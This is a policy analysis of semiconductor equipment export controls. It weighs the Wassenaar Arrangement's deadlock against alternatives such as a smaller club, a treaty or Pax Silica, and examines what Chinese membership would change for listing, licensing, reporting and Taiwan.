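The American argument for controlling chip equipment is based on the country buying it rather than on the item itself. The United States argues that China wants to lead in advanced computing and that its armed forces can draw on its civilian industry, so the United States should slow that industry as a whole. This reasoning can justify refusing China a fairly ordinary etching tool that nobody would list as a military concern if the buyer were Brazil.

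If Wolf is right, Russia's veto is only part of the problem. Without Russia, Wassenaar could more easily adopt the blocked entries on quantum computers because their military uses are reasonably clear, but it would still be a poor forum for agreeing to hold back another country's chip industry. Wolf and Weinstein wanted a wider mandate that explicitly included strategic aims and human rights, so that members could, for example, restrict surveillance technology because of how a government uses it.

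William Reinsch and James Lewis, another former American official who worked on the question at CSIS, have also looked to smaller groups of like-minded countries. Reinsch has doubts about dissolving Wassenaar, which suggests he would want a new group to work alongside it and leave its existing list in place.

Brunel (2024) goes further in *Adopt a treaty for semiconductor export control* and proposes a treaty devoted to chips. Unlike Wassenaar, a treaty could bind its parties, and a change of government would not end it as easily as an informal agreement. But parliaments would have to ratify it, and each change to a technical threshold could require diplomatic negotiation unless the treaty left such details to a committee.

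### Who would belong and how they would decide

For chip equipment, the smallest useful group would be the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Germany would be a natural addition because Zeiss and Trumpf make parts that every EUV machine needs, as would South Korea because it buys chipmaking tools and increasingly makes them. A new regime could also include Taiwan. Quantum computers or biotechnology would require different members, so a single regime might need several subgroups.

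The proposals address Wassenaar's deadlock mainly by admitting only governments with similar aims. Such a group can keep the consensus rule and still reach decisions. COCOM also worked by consensus, and its members shared an adversary.

But the governments that would have to found the replacement regime are themselves divided over the MATCH Act. Excluding Russia would remove its veto, but under consensus rules an ally could still block controls. The Netherlands would presumably use its vote to protect the servicing contracts of ASML, its largest technology company, as it now uses its own law. Majority voting would prevent one country from blocking controls, but no Dutch government is likely to join a body in which other members could vote to end ASML's business in China.

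A club could still be useful without agreeing on a ban. Members could tell each other when they refuse licences for immersion machines, which Wassenaar does not require. They could also agree on common wording sooner, and consult before one of them approved a sale that another had refused. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must rally its partners if it wants to keep this equipment from China. These modest steps would probably win more partners than a demand for a ban.

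### Whether Pax Silica could fill the role

The United States already leads a newer grouping that might look like such a club. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and other inputs for AI. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign then. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

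The Pax Silica declaration is a political statement with no legal force. Its aims include protecting sensitive technology, but it sets up no control list, does not require members to license anything, and has no system for reporting license refusals. Pax Silica therefore had no export control role of its own when it began, although members can use its meetings to discuss controls.

Pax Silica would need substantial changes to become an export control regime. Its members joined to invest in supply chains, and some, particularly the Gulf states, trade extensively with China and would gain little from restricting that trade. The Netherlands, which is indispensable for lithography, was not a founding signatory. However, Pax Silica does include Singapore and Israel, which are outside Wassenaar and have firms that supply chip equipment.

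### What stands in the way of a smaller club

European governments have been reluctant to name China as a target, and neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules do so. This gives the Dutch and Japanese governments some protection against charges of discrimination, and perhaps against retaliation. They would lose that protection if they joined a regime founded to counter China. The regime's members could state their purpose in neutral language, but then they would again have to justify each control by the nature of the item, which is the limitation Wolf wants to escape.

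The law is another obstacle, because many governments update their control lists by copying the regimes' lists, and some have little authority to restrict anything else. The European Commission worked around Russia's veto in 2025 by relying on promises that EU countries said they had made as Wassenaar members. That argument would not work for a new group with a different name and purpose, so the EU would need to amend its regulation or conclude a treaty, and until then each member state would have to act alone.

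A club defined by shared strategy would also leave out countries that now share a control list with the West. India spent years bringing its controls into line with Wassenaar's. Turkey has been a member since the founding, but it would be an awkward candidate because it has not joined Western sanctions on Russia. Mexico, Argentina and South Africa would probably stay outside too. None of these countries makes lithography machines, but goods can pass through any of them, and India is building its own chip industry.

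How much harm this would do depends on whether the club replaced Wassenaar or supplemented it. If it replaced the arrangement, these countries would have no agreed list to follow and no say in the new one. If it supplemented the arrangement, they would keep the present list, but the most important new entries would appear elsewhere and the common list would slowly go out of date, as it has already begun to do with the matching national lists of 2024. Supplementing Wassenaar is still much safer, because it keeps a shared description of thousands of less contested items that no smaller group could quickly persuade the rest of the world to adopt.

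## What Chinese membership would change for chip equipment controls

If China joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, it could block any new entry on the control list, but it would gain no right to buy chip equipment. EUV machines would stay on the list, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could keep all their national controls. Members would also no longer have to tell each other when they refuse a sale to China.

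Some of these effects follow from the arrangement's rules, while others depend on how governments would behave.

| Part of the system | What follows from the rules | What is a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| New entries | China could block any of them | How often it would, and whether Russia would block them anyway |
| Existing entries | Removal needs every member's consent | Whether members would become more reluctant to loosen entries |
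| Licences | Each government still decides alone | Whether some would treat a fellow member more gently |
| Reporting | Members need not report refused sales to China | How much they would still share once China could read it |
| National and plurilateral controls | They stay lawful | How much harder they would be to defend |

### What a second objector would add

Russia already blocks many of the additions that China would dislike, and one member's objection is enough to block a proposal. Chinese objections to the same proposals would make no difference until Russia stopped objecting, which could happen after a settlement of the war in Ukraine. Russia accepted new entries on chip technology before the invasion and might do so again if Western governments lifted their sanctions.

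Suppose, purely for illustration, that Russia blocks nine in ten proposals on chip equipment today and would block one in ten after a settlement, while China would block nine in ten at any time. China's veto matters only for proposals that Russia lets through. If the two decide independently, China would stop an extra 9 per cent of all proposals today (0.1 × 0.9) and an extra 81 per cent after a settlement (0.9 × 0.9). The two would probably coordinate in practice, but China's veto would still matter most when Russia's relations with the West improved.

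Two objectors are also harder to satisfy than one. Western members might win Russia's consent to a lithography entry by easing a control on something else Russia wants to buy, but that would not satisfy China, which wants the lithography machine itself.

China might not reject a proposed entry outright, especially if it were the only objector. It could propose a weaker threshold and then accept the entry. With chip equipment, a small change in the threshold can decide whether the entry has any effect. An entry that covered only machines more advanced than those China wanted to buy would look like a compromise but would not restrict the purchases China wanted to make.

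The arrangement's annual budget also requires consensus, so China could hold up unrelated business to get its way on the control list. There is no public record of Russia doing this.

### Why EUV machines would stay listed

China would have to persuade all 42 present members to take EUV machines off the list. The United States alone could prevent it.

Members have loosened the lithography entry before, though, which is why immersion machines are unlisted today. Until the plenary of December 2014, the entry covered machines that used light with a wavelength shorter than 245 nanometres, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015). Every machine that used 193-nanometre light therefore needed a licence. The plenary lowered the limit to wavelengths shorter than 193 nanometres, and the separate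 limit on feature size from 95 nanometres to 45. The bureau explained that both lithography and the chips that mattered to armed forces had advanced.

Members made that change without China, and reversing it would require Russia's consent. If China joined, they would need its consent too. Once members agree to loosen an entry, any one of them can block tightening it again.

If China were a member, the United States and Japan would presumably see reason to resist even routine loosening of controls, because they might never be able to undo it. Their own exporters would then face outdated controls for longer.

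### Whether members get easier licences

Russia's experience as a member suggests that membership gives a buyer very little protection from export controls. On 25 November 2026 the EU tightened its restrictions on dual-use exports to 15 more Russian entities, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026). The war explains most of the present restrictions, but the United States began tightening its rules earlier. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew certain licence exceptions for Russia, so exporters had to apply for licences they had not needed before.

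India's case gives more support to the idea that membership leads to looser US controls. Members admitted India in December 2017, but the United States did not ease its licensing until August 2018, through a separate rule in the Federal Register (2018). The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for one of its two categories of national security control and made India the 37th country with wide access to a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. The department cited India's membership of three of the four export control regimes and its recognition by the United States as a Major Defense Partner. China is unlikely to get that recognition.

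No general privilege follows automatically from membership in American, European or Japanese rules. Each government chooses its own favoured destinations.

| Rule | Who benefits | Members left out | Non-members included |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Country Group A:1 | Most Wassenaar members | Malta, Russia, Ukraine | None |
| EU general authorisation EU001 | Nine destinations, including the United States and Japan | South Korea, India, Turkey, Mexico, Russia and others | Iceland |
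| Japan's Group A | 27 countries | India, Turkey, Mexico, Russia and others | None |

The American group comes closest to rewarding states simply for being members, but officials can still leave a member out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* defines the group as the Wassenaar members except Malta, Russia and Ukraine. The bureau's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 743* still counted Russia as a member for reporting purposes in June 2025, so the American list of members is separate from the list of states that benefit.

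The United States also has a favoured group for members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), but it leaves China out even though China is a member. In 2018 China was the only NSG member left out, though Washington has since removed Russia and Belarus as well. China remains in the American group of countries that face tighter controls for national security reasons.

In the EU, exporters can use the EU001 authorisation to ship most dual-use goods without applying for a licence each time. ASML cannot use it to send an EUV machine to South Korea, although South Korea has been a Wassenaar member since 1996. A narrower authorisation does cover some telecommunications equipment for China, which is not a member.

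A government can withdraw such a privilege during a political quarrel. Japan removed South Korea from its most favoured group in August 2019, amid a dispute over wartime forced labour, and restored it in July 2023, though both countries were Wassenaar members throughout.

Chinese companies can also get easier access without China joining the Wassenaar Arrangement. Under the American validated end-user programme, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *China Export Control Information*, a factory with a good record of civil use can receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The United States grants this status to particular companies, so it can approve one Chinese factory and refuse another.

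Membership might still help China in close cases. A Dutch or South Korean official who already wanted to approve a sale could cite China's membership and good record in the arrangement as a reason to use national discretion in its favour. The official's superiors could reject that argument.

### What members would stop reporting

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, members have to report a refused sale only if the buyer is in a state outside the arrangement. If the Netherlands refuses to license an EUV machine for a Chinese factory today, the refusal should appear in its half-yearly totals of refusals, with China as the destination. If China joined, the Netherlands would not have to report it.

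The notices about undercutting would lapse too, so if one member refused to sell China a sensitive item, another could approve the same sale without telling anyone.

The loss of information would be modest for lithography. Immersion machines are not on the common list, so members do not currently report refusals to sell them. A Dutch company is the only maker of EUV machines, so no other country can undercut a Dutch refusal. Members would lose more information about sensitive goods that several countries make, such as advanced sensors.

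Members could extend the reporting rule to sales between themselves, but that would need consensus, and earlier attempts to strengthen reporting failed. In December 1999 the United States proposed that members report individual exports and stop approving sales that another member had refused. Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked the changes, according to Grimmett's briefing for the US Congress, *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006).

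Meanwhile, China would see what members report about everyone else. Refusal notices can list agents as well as the buyer, so one could include a Chinese trading company that tried to buy sensors for Iran. Beijing could use the information to stop the company, or to warn it that foreign governments were watching.

Members also exchange information about suspicious weapons projects, smuggling routes and procurement networks in non-member states. If China joined, the other members would probably move much of this exchange to private channels.

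China would also see draft proposals for the control list and the reasons for them. It would learn little new about immersion lithography, because the Dutch government has already published its thresholds. It could learn more from proposals on newer technologies, since they indicate which performance levels other governments consider useful to armed forces.

### What would happen to controls outside the list

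National controls would remain lawful if China joined Wassenaar, because the American, Dutch and Japanese controls all rest on laws that do not require agreement among Wassenaar members. In 2003, the members also adopted an understanding on controlling dual-use items that are not on the common list. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, uses American controls as its standard, so Wassenaar membership would not exempt China from it.

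Chinese membership would make the chip equipment controls more awkward to defend. Chinese diplomats could ask at every plenary why several members were jointly restricting another, and quote the regime's founding commitment not to target any state. Members could answer, as they already can when Russia complains, that each is solely responsible for its own licences. But China is a much larger trading partner than Russia, and it could link the dispute to its rare earth exports.

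The members that now agree on controls without Russia would also have to work around China. They could still meet separately and copy each other's control list entries, but they would find it harder to present a shared text as a draft that Wassenaar would adopt once a single obstructive member relented.

Some governments depend on regime lists more than others. In *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Kevin Wolf (2024), the former American export control official who wants a new regime, said that allied laws are "largely based on, and limited to" the kinds of control that the regimes cover. He urged the United States to help allies acquire wider legal powers. A government without such powers cannot simply copy the Dutch rule when Wassenaar members are deadlocked, so a lasting Chinese veto would restrict it more than it would restrict the Netherlands.

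The European Commission has relied on commitments that EU governments made as Wassenaar members. It could still do so if China joined, because its argument does not depend on who else belongs. But as a member, China could correctly say in public that the arrangement had never agreed to those commitments, as Russia already can.

### One machine in three cases

Suppose the Netherlands proposes lowering the factor in the common lithography entry's feature-size formula from 0.35 to 0.25. The calculated feature size for immersion machines would then fall below the 45-nanometre threshold, and the machines would need a licence. ASML then applies to sell one to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and the Dutch government refuses.

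| Stage | China outside | China inside | No regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Goes to 41 other members | Goes to 42, including the country that most wants the machine | Goes to Tokyo and Washington |
| Negotiation | Russia objects | Russia or China objects, or China offers a weaker threshold | Three governments settle the wording |
| Result | No listing, so the Dutch control the machine nationally | The same | Matching national controls |
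| Licence application | The Dutch government decides | The same | The same |
| After the refusal | No Wassenaar report, because the machine is unlisted | No report, even if the machine were listed | Private contact between governments |

SMIC does not get the machine in any of the three cases. The Dutch government refuses each time under the same national power, which requires no foreign government's consent. The cases differ in how many other countries adopt the control and whether they hear about the refusal.

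Chinese membership would make a difference if Russia stopped blocking the proposal. If China were still outside the regime, the proposal could then pass. All members would undertake to control immersion machines, and governments that copy the list, such as Singapore's, would probably follow. The change would take about a year to reach EU law, but the Dutch rule would apply in the meantime. Members would also start reporting refused sales to China. If China were a member, it could prevent all of this with a single objection.

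Without a regime, the Netherlands could reach agreement sooner, since only the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon make immersion machines. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, favoured this kind of approach in 2022, with small groups of countries agreeing on controls one technology at a time, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Wassenaar Can’t ‘Adapt’ to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says*.

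The three governments would have difficulty getting help from others. They would have to persuade South Korea, Singapore and Israel separately, and some governments would need new legislation because they would have no agreed list to copy. Old controls would not end immediately. COCOM closed in 1994, but the United States used COCOM's membership to define a favoured country group until May 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security switched to Wassenaar's.

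Cryogenic etchers would raise a different problem. They chill the wafer far below freezing so that plasma can cut deep, narrow holes through the many layers of a flash memory chip. Japanese and American companies lead in the technology, but Chinese firms also make good etchers. If Japan proposed adding cryogenic etchers to the control list while China was outside the regime, an opponent could argue that buyers would turn to the Chinese company AMEC.

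The same argument led the United States in 2015 to let American companies ship plasma etchers to civil buyers without individual licences. If China joined, AMEC would no longer count as a supplier outside the regime. That would strengthen the formal case for listing the etcher, but China, as a member, could block the listing.

### The best case for letting China in

The best argument for admitting China is that it would take on obligations to Wassenaar members, covering its own exports, that it does not have today. It would undertake to control every item on the common list, including chip equipment that its firms may soon export. It would report every six months on its arms deliveries to non-members, giving quantities and, for most weapons, the model. It would also have to tell the other members when it approved a sensitive dual-use sale that one of them had refused.

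A control list has less effect when a major supplier can ignore it. COCOM members used similar reasoning about Russia in 1995. Grimmett records that the United States did not want Russia among the founders while Russia was selling weapons to Iran, but other members would not start the new body without Russia. China is now a far more important supplier of electronics than Russia was then.

There is some evidence that China would keep at least part of the bargain. It has let the NSG update its lists for two decades, and it already borrows many Wassenaar entries. Membership would also make it harder for China to tell developing countries that the regime was a closed club.

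But the reporting duties would not cover the Chinese exports that currently worry other members most. China would not have to report dual-use sales to Russia, or refusals of them, because Russia is a member. It also would not have to report refusals to supply Japan and most EU countries, which are members too. Many of its controls on critical minerals would also go unreported, because the common list covers few of those materials.

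China's reaction to European sanctions in 2026 also casts doubt on how it would respond to questions about such sales. On 24 July, China banned dual-use exports to 14 EU entities, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026). The commerce ministry cited international non-proliferation obligations, but its spokesperson also said the ban was a response to the EU sanctioning 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong as part of a package against Russia.

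Because the numbers match, retaliation seems a likelier explanation than an assessment of which European companies might spread weapons. The episode suggests that Beijing would resist pressure over its companies' trade with Russia, though no Wassenaar rule would require China to disclose that trade. It does not prove that China would break Wassenaar's rules, since a government can retaliate against sanctions and still report its arms sales accurately.

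Admitting China would give members some useful information about its arms sales to countries such as Pakistan and Myanmar. In return, China would get a permanent veto over controls on the chipmaking equipment it wants to buy. That is a poor exchange for the members that make the equipment, though a country more worried about Chinese weapons in its own region could reasonably disagree.

### Whether conditions could make admission safer

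Members have set political conditions for membership before. The United States accepted Russia's participation after Russia promised in June 1995 to sign no new arms contracts with Iran and to sell it no nuclear reprocessing equipment. In November 2000, Russia told the United States that it was withdrawing from the promise. It remained a member because the arrangement has no way to expel one.

Members would therefore need to secure whatever they wanted from China before admitting it. They could ask it to publish licensing figures, adopt the whole dual-use list and report its arms deliveries voluntarily for several years. If Russia agreed, they could also extend the reporting rules to sales between members while China still had no vote. China could still change course later, but members would have a record to judge it by.

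A trial membership without a vote would protect chip equipment controls better than full membership. The current rules allow neither trial members nor observers, so all 42 members would have to agree to create one. China would probably not want a trial membership, because it would have to disclose its exports without getting the veto that makes membership valuable.

Getting China to promise not to block chip equipment entries would be even harder. China would want something in return, most obviously licences for the machines it cannot buy now. The arrangement cannot grant licences, because each government decides on its own exports. The United States and the Netherlands could negotiate such a deal with China directly, but then China would have little need to join.

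### What it would mean for Taiwan

Taiwan has little prospect of becoming a member, since most members do not recognise it as a state. If China joined, its veto would remove whatever chance remained.

The effect on Taiwan's controls would be smaller. Taiwan bases its dual-use list on the EU's, so it can pick up European additions that Wassenaar has not agreed on. It also restricts buyers under its own law, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of companies that need special permission. A Chinese veto at Wassenaar would not stop either practice.

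Taiwan gets better treatment than some members when it buys controlled goods. The United States puts it in the same country group as Malta and South Africa, which has limited access to the Strategic Trade Authorization exception. Japan restricted exports of some chip equipment in 2023 but lets exporters use simplified licences to send it to Taiwan. China's admission would not oblige either government to change how it treats Taiwan.

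Reporting would be a more serious problem. Members report what they sell to non-members, which would no longer include China but would still include Taiwan. If the United States reports its arms deliveries to Taiwan through the arrangement, China would receive the quantities and many of the model names every six months. Members would also have to report when they refused to export listed dual-use goods to Taiwan, while refusals to export the same goods to China would go unreported.

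China might find it awkward to request this information, because the reports concern states outside the arrangement and China says Taiwan is part of its territory. The United States could also leave Taiwan out of its reports, since members exchange information voluntarily. China could likewise leave out its sales to Pakistan.
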